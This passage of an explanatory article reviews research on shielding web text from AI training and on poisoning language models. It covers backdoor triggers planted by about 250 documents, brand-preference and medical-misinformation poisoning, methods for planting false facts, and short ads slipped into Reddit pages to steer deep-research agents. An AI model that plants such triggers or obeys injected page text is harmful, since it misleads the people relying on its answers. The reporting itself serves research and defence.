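Hidden words are harder to delete with a simple rule because they can be any words. But an extractor may remove them, and they protected the text less well than invisible characters in most tests. On the Enron emails, at a budget of 0.4, the AUC was 0.979 with hidden words placed before the hardest words and 0.892 with invisible characters.

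If the characters survive, the protection seems to last. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model on protected news articles, then on other, normal articles. Earlier research had found that this kind of continued training can bring back private details a model seemed to have forgotten, but here the AUC for the protected texts fell further, from 0.75 to 0.6.

### Would a model have memorised the page anyway?

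The unprotected models in these experiments memorised their training texts so well that membership inference was often almost perfect. Such memorisation is common in fine-tuning, where a model may train on a small dataset many times. In pre-training, a model often trains on a page only once, among billions of others.

Membership inference works much less well on such models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one of the strongest known versions of the test. It compares the model with 128 others, each trained on a random half of the same collection, to estimate the loss on a text with and without training on it. On models with up to a billion parameters, trained for one pass over their data, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70.

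Training on repeated data raised the AUC substantially. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

Tests that don't require training extra models do even worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts already used to pre-train the Pythia models with texts from the same collection that hadn't been used yet. None of the tests did significantly better than guessing on any of the models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

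An essay that appears on only one website may therefore need little protection from being memorised word for word. The essays most at risk are probably those that other sites have copied, because they appear many times in a model's training data. Their authors can't add invisible characters to those copies.

A low AUC also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will recite a text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference identified a text and how easily they could extract it from the model.

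### Unlearnable text and the "!" at the end of a review

ExpShield aims to keep a model from memorising one text. Researchers have also developed unlearnable text, which is meant to be useless as training material. They alter the text so that a model trained on it performs poorly on new, unaltered examples.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to error-minimising noise, a technique first used on images. It adds faint noise to each training image to make the correct label as easy as possible to predict. The model learns to predict the label from the noise without having to learn what the image shows, so it can't classify new images that don't contain the noise.

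Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted this to text. Formally, they looked for the change $\eta$ to each text $x$ that gives the lowest loss on its label $y$, while the model's parameters $\theta$ are also being trained to lower the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\eta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i \text{ with change } \eta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In their version, each change replaces one word. The search was slow and could damage the text. For example, it changed a film review's praise for "humor and lightness" to "humor and commander-in-chief".

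The researchers found that the replacement words mostly served as labels. In news articles, five words accounted for at least 88% of the replacements in each category. A much simpler change should therefore work as well, such as ending every positive review with "!" and every negative one with "@". With hints like these, BERT soon predicted the training labels almost perfectly. It barely changed after about 250 training steps, and by then it had learned little about the reviews.

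The effect can be limited to one subject. The researchers added the letter "a" to news articles in the "World" category and left the other three categories unchanged. BERT then classified only 1.5% of new "World" articles correctly, but 93% of the others.

The method also worked when some authors didn't take part. A model trained on 5% of the film reviews improved by 6 points when the researchers added the other 95%, but by only 1 point when those reviews contained hints.

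The hints work because the model is trained only to predict each review's label. A web page in pre-training has no such label, and a model that learns to predict an exclamation mark at the end of a review still has to predict all the words before it.

### RegText and rare words

*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) tests a similar approach on larger models. Its method, RegText, adds words that are rare in the dataset but strongly associated with one label. In film reviews, the name of an admired director, such as Nolan, might qualify. The word "good" is also associated with praise but is too common.

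RegText ranks each word $w$ for a label $y$ with this score:

$$\text{score}(w,y) = \text{PMI}_3(w,y) - 2\log_2(1 + F_w)$$

PMI measures how much more often the word and the label occur together than they would by chance. The 3 marks a version that doesn't favour words that occur only once. $F_w$ is the number of times the word appears, so the second part lowers the score of common words. RegText inserts the top-ranked words at random places, about one for every 100 words.

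The table shows accuracy on new examples before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on normal text and after fine-tuning on RegText's version. Polarity is a set of tasks about whether language is positive or negative.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Normal text | RegText |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, film reviews | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, film reviews | 94.7% | 97.0% | 74.0% |
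| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 72.9% | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Mistral-7B, polarity | 15.4% | 66.1% | 57.9% |

Across six models and three tasks, RegText left the model worse than before fine-tuning in nine of 18 cases. In the other nine, the model still learned something, sometimes a lot.

Much of the effect came simply from adding unrelated words. Training on normal text improved Llama-3.1-8B by 31.3 points on polarity, compared with 20.3 for text with random extra words and 12.5 for RegText. A company could also recover some of the lost improvement by varying the RegText data. When Java and colleagues swapped in synonyms and added spelling mistakes, the model improved by 18.5 points.

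### How TextCloak trains a rewriter

Label hints don't suit models that write answers in their own words. For these models, *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) proposes using a language model to rewrite each question in a dataset so that it still reads naturally but is bad training material, while leaving the answers unchanged.

The rewriter starts as an ordinary copy of Llama-3-8B and learns by trial and error:

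1. The researchers give it a batch of questions with their answers, and it writes four different versions of the batch.
2. They fine-tune a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each version for one step.
3. They test each copy on a few normal questions that weren't in the batch. The worse a copy does, the higher the reward for the version it trained on.
4. They reduce the reward if the new questions have drifted too far from the original meaning or sound less natural.
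5. They adjust the rewriter to make versions with above-average rewards more likely, then repeat the process with another batch.

The reward for each version is

$$r = L + \min(S_{\text{meaning}} - 0.9,\ 0) + \min(S_{\text{natural}} - 0.9,\ 0)$$

$L$ is the loss on the normal questions. The two $S$ scores are at most 1 and reduce the reward only when they fall below 0.9. Suppose the four versions produce losses of 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6, and the only score below 0.9 is the last version's meaning score of 0.7. The last version's reward is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the third version has the highest reward, 1.5.

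The rewriter's changes can be very small. In one maths problem, it added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint". Zhao and colleagues believe such cues give the model a shortcut that doesn't help with new problems.

People and AI judges rated the rewritten questions as fluent as the originals and almost as easy to answer. The rewritten questions had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 17.8 for the originals, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would be unlikely to remove them.

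Training the rewriter took 1.5 to 20 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset. Once trained, the rewriter took less than two seconds per question.

### What TextCloak did to Qwen3-8B

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on six sets of questions and tested it on new ones. Four earlier methods, including RegText, lowered the model's average score by between 1.8 and 2.3 points. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered it slightly more, by 2.7 points, while TextCloak lowered it by 17.7 points.

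| Test | Before fine-tuning | Normal questions | TextCloak | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% | 54.2 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% | 26.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% | 9.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 7.3 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% | 5.5 |
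| MATH (competition maths) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 4.0 |

The average is misleading because ARC-Challenge and MedQA account for three quarters of the total drop in scores. On the other four tests, TextCloak lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points.

Fine-tuning on the protected questions still gave the model 78% of its normal improvement on MATH, 57% on RACE and 28% on MMLU-Pro. A company that took these questions would therefore have gained something from them. The HumanEval result is hard to judge because the test had only 32 problems.

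On ARC-Challenge and MedQA, however, the model became much worse than it was at the start. This amounts to data poisoning, since it does more than keep the model from learning. A company would probably notice the damage and return to the original model, which would suit the owner of the questions.

It is less clear why the method works. The researchers also trained a rewriter with no reward for causing damage, only penalties for changing the meaning or sounding unnatural. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the questions it rewrote still lowered the model's MedQA score from 67.3% to 47.0%, compared with 41.2% for the full method. Perhaps some of the harm comes from a difference in style between the training and test questions, rather than from the cues.

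TextCloak also lowered the scores of models that hadn't been used to train the rewriter, but by very different amounts. GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 48.6% to 23.1%, but Mistral-7B's score on RACE fell only from 77.6% to 76.3%. On ARC-Challenge, TextCloak lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 74.2% to 59.7%, but adding five random tokens to the end of each question instead lowered it to 51.2%. Some of these models seem to lose accuracy easily under this kind of fine-tuning, whatever the researchers did to the questions.

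### Paraphrasing and diluting the protected questions

A company that suspected tampering could have another model paraphrase the questions before training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing, changing capital letters and deleting punctuation all failed to remove the effect. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed examples, worked best, but much of the damage remained. TextCloak is therefore harder to undo than invisible characters.

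The researchers also mixed protected questions with normal ones from similar datasets. When 20% of the 1,000 training questions were protected with TextCloak, the model's score still fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA. They got similar results when the other 80% were clean questions from the same dataset.

It is surprising that about 200 gently reworded questions could do so much harm among 800 normal ones, and another team should try to replicate the result. The dilution tests used the two datasets on which TextCloak had worked best, so they don't show what dilution would do on MATH or RACE, where the effect was weak even without it.

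### Would TextCloak work on an ordinary web page?

TextCloak alters only the question and not the answer, so it works only on text that pairs questions with answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using it for community question-and-answer posts and course materials. A site that publishes practice exams might benefit if a company fine-tuned a model on its questions.

An essay has no question to rewrite, and in pre-training a model learns to predict the whole text, not just an answer at the end. TextCloak also instructs its rewriter to preserve all the factual content, so a model trained on the new version would still encounter every fact. Nothing in the experiments suggests it would fail to learn them.

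The researchers also used far less data than companies use to pre-train a model, fine-tuning on no more than 1,200 questions per dataset. They mostly adjusted a small set of added parameters. TextCloak was less effective when they trained all of the model's parameters, as companies normally do in pre-training.

A more basic objection for many writers is that TextCloak publishes a machine's rewording of their text, while ExpShield keeps every word they chose. A translator who cares about an essay's phrasing is unlikely to accept rewording as a way to protect it.

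### How researchers have broken unlearnable data

Most attempts to defeat unlearnable data concern images, and their results are discouraging for anyone who wants lasting protection. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* that an image classifier learns real features at first. In one example, its accuracy on new images rose for about three passes through the protected data, then fell sharply as it began to rely on the added noise.

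They designed a training method that detects this moment. The noise makes the network sort images into unusually neat groups. When the groups become too neat, the method returns to an earlier saved copy of the model and slows learning, starting with the first layers. It defeated every kind of protection they tested.

Starting from a pre-trained model can weaken the protection even without a countermeasure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned a pre-trained classifier on ten categories of images. It reached 84.1% accuracy with normal images and 61.8% with error-minimising noise. With another protection method, designed to work across different models, it reached 82.7%, so that method had almost no effect. Pre-trained models already recognise useful features, so they rely less on the shortcut.

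This may also explain why the older text methods hardly affected Qwen3-8B, since a language model has learned a great deal before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues say they measure the damage directly for this reason. Li, Xu and colleagues likewise developed a stronger method for images, which ties the noise to wrong labels. It reduced the pre-trained classifier's accuracy to 14.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

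These results don't show that TextCloak will fail in the same way, because text and images differ and Zhao and colleagues didn't test staged training like Dang's. But authors have to choose a method before they publish, while a company that has saved the page can try again whenever someone finds a better way to undo the protection.

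## Can a few poisoned pages change what a model says?

A few hundred pages in the training data can plant a hidden response in a model, though they are far too few to make the model worse in general. Planting a false fact usually takes more text, especially if many other pages state the truth. But if a chatbot reads web pages while answering a question, one page or even one sentence can change its answer.

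### 250 documents and a trigger word

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly ran the 250-document experiment that Nagy and Poison Fountain appear to rely on. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to make models write gibberish whenever their input contained a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets.

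Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, three for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

To test a model, they gave it 300 normal passages with and without the trigger at the end and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The table shows the results for 250 poisoned documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The increases are approximate readings from late in training.

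| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack worked at every model size tested, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, it didn't work reliably at any size.

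### Why the count mattered and not the share

The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. In the 600-million-parameter model, the gibberish appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. A model learns nothing from a gardening page about what should follow "SUDO" in angle brackets, so adding a million such pages does little to undo the poisoning. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution.

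Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. They tested this with a different trigger, which made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Varying the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% again made little difference. But the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each update contained many of them, which is consistent with their suggestion.

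Further training on clean text alone gradually made the model less likely to switch to German.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

### 250 pages don't ruin a model

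The models wrote normal text when the trigger was absent, so the experiment doesn't support Nagy's claim that about 200 pages can ruin a whole model. The attack was designed to leave normal behaviour intact, and the fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned models.

It is also uncertain how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues didn't put their pre-trained models through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and earlier studies disagree about whether planted behaviours survive it. Anthropic says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviour.

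Anthropic mentions one use that would interest a website owner. If a model had learned to write gibberish after a trigger, an owner could put the trigger on a page to stop the model from using that page. But the poisoned documents would first have to get through data cleaning, and the planted response would have to last through later training. Even then, a company that learned of the trigger could delete it from any page its chatbot reads.

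### Teaching a model to prefer Boeing

A more realistic poisoner might want a model to favour a company. Graf and colleagues tested this with rivals such as Boeing and Airbus, using models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They pre-trained the models on the poisoned text, then gave them normal assistant training without poison.

A score of 50% means that a model favours neither rival. The table shows how many points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size.

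| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before assistant training | 0.001%, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The number of poisoned tokens seems to matter more than their share of the training data here too. With 0.01% poison, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose by 9.5 points. With 0.001% poison, a model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose by 11.1 points.

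Assistant training removed most of the preference, particularly in the larger models. The researchers used only 20 test pairs for each rivalry, so the remaining two or three points could be due to chance.

The poison in the table looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Graf and colleagues also tried unlabeled plain text, which is closer to what a website would publish. In the largest model, the plain text added 18.2 points before assistant training and nothing afterwards. On this evidence, a company that plants praise for itself across the web may influence a raw model but have little effect on the chatbot people use.

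### Vaccine misinformation in a training set

In the best-known study of planted falsehoods, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular training dataset, with false medical articles written by an AI model. They reported that models trained on the altered data gave more harmful answers even when the false text made up only 0.001% of the training tokens.

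One test included 2,000 poisoned articles about vaccines among 100 billion training tokens. The articles cost $5 to generate, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to a passage from the study that Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. The rest of the headline, "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised", greatly exaggerates a 4.8% increase.

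The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so a company that relied on those tests would miss the problem. But the result means the poison hadn't made the models generally worse at medical questions. However, TechSpot reports that models trained on more misinformation gave more harmful answers even about medical subjects the researchers hadn't targeted.

Alber and colleagues estimated that it would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100, to plant vaccine misinformation in a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. This assumes that the poisoner needs a fixed share of the data. Far fewer articles might be enough if their number matters instead, as Souly and colleagues found when they poisoned models with a secret trigger. But that finding may not apply to vaccines, because a training set also contains plenty of accurate text about them, and a larger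 one contains more.

TechSpot also reports that instruction tuning, a form of assistant training, didn't remove the misinformation. This conflicts with what happened to the preference for Boeing. The two studies planted different things and measured them differently, so it isn't clear how much of a planted falsehood usually survives.

The researchers reduced the harm without finding the poisoned articles. They checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, and this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

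### When true and false statements compete

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured how the balance between true and false statements affects a model. They trained Qwen2.5 models that had already learned facts such as the capital of France on more text about 52 facts. Some of this text gave a believable wrong answer, such as Marseille.

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that repeated the falsehood |
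|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The models therefore repeated false statements more than half the time only when those statements heavily outnumbered true ones. The paper's abstract makes the effect sound stronger, because it reports that poisoning of "50–100%" changed over 55% of answers.

The models tended to keep preferring the true answer for a while, then switch to the false one within a short stretch of training. When every statement was false, a shift was visible after only about 100,000 tokens.

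This was a harsh test because all the extra training text was about the target facts. A company updating a model on new web pages would include very little text about any one of these facts. The percentages measure the effect of training directly on conflicting true and false statements, not how much of the web someone would need to poison.

### A model can repeat a falsehood without acting on it

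Even a model that repeats a false fact may not use it consistently. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same number of true statements.

The poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program had eight cards with city names. It sent the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers.

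| Model | False capital preferred directly | False card picked, true training | False card picked, false training | Correct card picked, true training | Correct card picked, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

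Llama-3.1-8B almost always favored the false capital when tested directly, but its answers in the game still led to the true one 88.4% of the time. The false training changed how the model completed a sentence about France much more than it changed its other information about the country.

Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but false cards accounted for only 10.3 of those points. Some of its answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, and the combined answers could point to a third city.

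False facts themselves did little general damage. After training on false statements about capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But training on true ones lowered its score by almost as much, and the difference of 0.31 points could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from training repeatedly on a narrow subject.

### Arson arrests that didn't happen

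Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on a text collection in which 100 passages from these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then used 12 questions to request summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the questions didn't mention arson. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on unrelated text.

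Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others repeated the story but said that police had arrested 13, 18 or 133 people.

The false wording affected models' answers more than the false number did. Models repeated the false claim about arrests in 58.3% of answers when the researchers wrote new passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct figure of 24. They never repeated it when the passages gave the figure as 183 but described the charges correctly. Models may therefore pick up a planted story more easily than a planted statistic, although these tests covered only one set of claims.

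### Can later training remove a false fact?

Training on other subjects didn't remove the false capitals. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a model gave the false capital in 121 of 165 answers. After further training on text that didn't mention the countries involved, it gave the false capital in 146.

Training on true statements worked much better for direct questions. In one experiment, models that had seen only false statements about certain capitals came to prefer the true ones at least 96.4% of the time. But their accuracy in the game was still only 10.8%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Clean models given the same training scored 88.4%.

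The damage was much smaller when the original training had included true statements beside the false ones. After correction, those models scored 82.7% in the game. Such a mixture is closer to what's on the web, where a poisoner can add false pages but can't delete other people's.

### How many documents does one false fact need?

Researchers say that a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) doesn't measure how a model's belief in one false fact grows with the number of pages that state it, although its figures can seem to show this: 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

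Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would accept any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, then put in the prompt one of 80 other false facts that it had never seen in training documents. The percentages show how often the model acted on the new claim without mentioning the prompt as its source.

The untrained model scored 8%. In one place, the paper wrongly gives this as the result with one document, which makes the effect of adding more documents look larger than it was. None of these numbers show how many web pages it takes to plant a fact.

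Experiments that do plant individual facts tend to use a lot of text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 per fact when they needed models with planted facts for comparison. These amounts were enough for the method to work, but they weren't the minimum. They are still far more than 250 documents, and the researchers added them by fine-tuning a finished model, so they didn't have to get them past a company's filters.

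### Famous facts and facts found nowhere else

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join BRICS, a group of large developing countries. Others, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance, contradicted basic science.

Their documents imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and described a world in which the false fact was true. The model used most of the believable false facts in practical tasks and defended them in a debate with another model. In one test of the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven.

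Training instilled obvious falsehoods less firmly. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. The model still had everything else it had learned about gravity, which contradicted the planted law.

Churina and colleagues found that common facts changed more than specialised ones, which looks like the opposite result. But they trained on almost nothing except the target facts and compared only the probabilities of two short answers. A model can give the wrong answer a higher probability in that test and still have plenty of knowledge that conflicts with it, as the capitals game showed.

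A model may not learn a planted fact that appears on only one page, even though no other page contradicts it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. If a translator invented a prize and mentioned it once on their own website, a model trained on that page would probably be unable to name the prize. The same is true of real information that appears on only one page.

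False claims are therefore probably easiest to plant through training when they concern an obscure subject and are repeated across many pages. False claims about a famous subject are harder to plant because the training data also contains many accurate pages about it.

Consistent answers also have an advantage over random ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on problems that appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the right answer, where 50% would mean no preference. Much smaller models did no better than chance.

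In larger models, the preference for the right answer disappeared when the errors followed a rule that the model could learn. The right answer's share fell from 55% to 43%. This is a disadvantage for Poison Fountain, whose errors vary from page to page. A thousand different mistakes about the Earth's radius would compete with one another as well as with the correct figure.

### The hot-dog champion

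In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating his ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account.

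Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was testing a tip that people were already using this trick all over the internet. He had chosen a subject with no competition, and Google's search data for it was a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. A chatbot searching for the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism would have found little except his article.

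Schneier's title is misleading, because there is no sign that Germain poisoned any training data. A day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a new model on it and release the model. The chatbots evidently found the article through a web search while answering. A model is very unlikely to retain an invented fact that appeared on only one page of its training data, but one page can be enough to change a chatbot's answer when it searches the web.

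### Thirteen words on Reddit

A poisoner can add text to an existing page without writing a whole article or running a website. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI systems that search the web, read many pages and write a report with citations. For common subjects, such as investments or restaurants, these systems kept returning to the same pages on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia, where anyone can add text.

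The researchers added a short advertisement to one of these pages. The systems retrieved planted text as short as 13 words in 57% to 76% of their runs on a subject and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes how researchers added a sentence to a Reddit comment recommending a restaurant called Sol Azteca for "the best Mexican food near Austin". When they asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, the AI search system recommended Sol Azteca and linked to the Reddit discussion.

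The researchers intercepted pages on their way to the AI system and added the text there, without posting any of it online. A real advertisement would have to get past Reddit's moderators, so the success rates may be lower in practice. But moderators may struggle to catch one sentence recommending a restaurant, since people write such sentences all the time.

Ignoring every page that the public can edit stopped the attack, but it also made the reports worse. Simple programs that looked for anything unusual in the pages or reports didn't reliably detect the attack.

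### Why the trick needs a readable page

As with the fake historian on the George Washington page, these tricks work only because the AI reads the planted text successfully.

The system has to find the text before it can use it. Triedman told 404 Media that a snippet is especially convincing when it closely resembles the user's question, which is why the restaurant advertisement began with "the best Mexican food near Austin". Scrambling those words would make the advertisement match the question less closely.

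The system also has to interpret the text. In another test, the researchers planted a comment saying that SilverPath, an invented dating app, "consistently emerges as the top choice" for divorced men over 50. The AI's answer paraphrased this, describing SilverPath as "particularly beneficial" for those men, so it had identified what the comment was recommending and for whom.

An owner who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim should therefore write it as clearly as possible. Keeping a chatbot from understanding a page requires unclear text instead.

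A false claim that a chatbot finds through a search can also lose its effect quickly, because the next search may find a correction. On the day Schneier wrote about the hot-dog contest, one of his readers asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about it. Grok still named Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion but explained that he had made the whole thing up.
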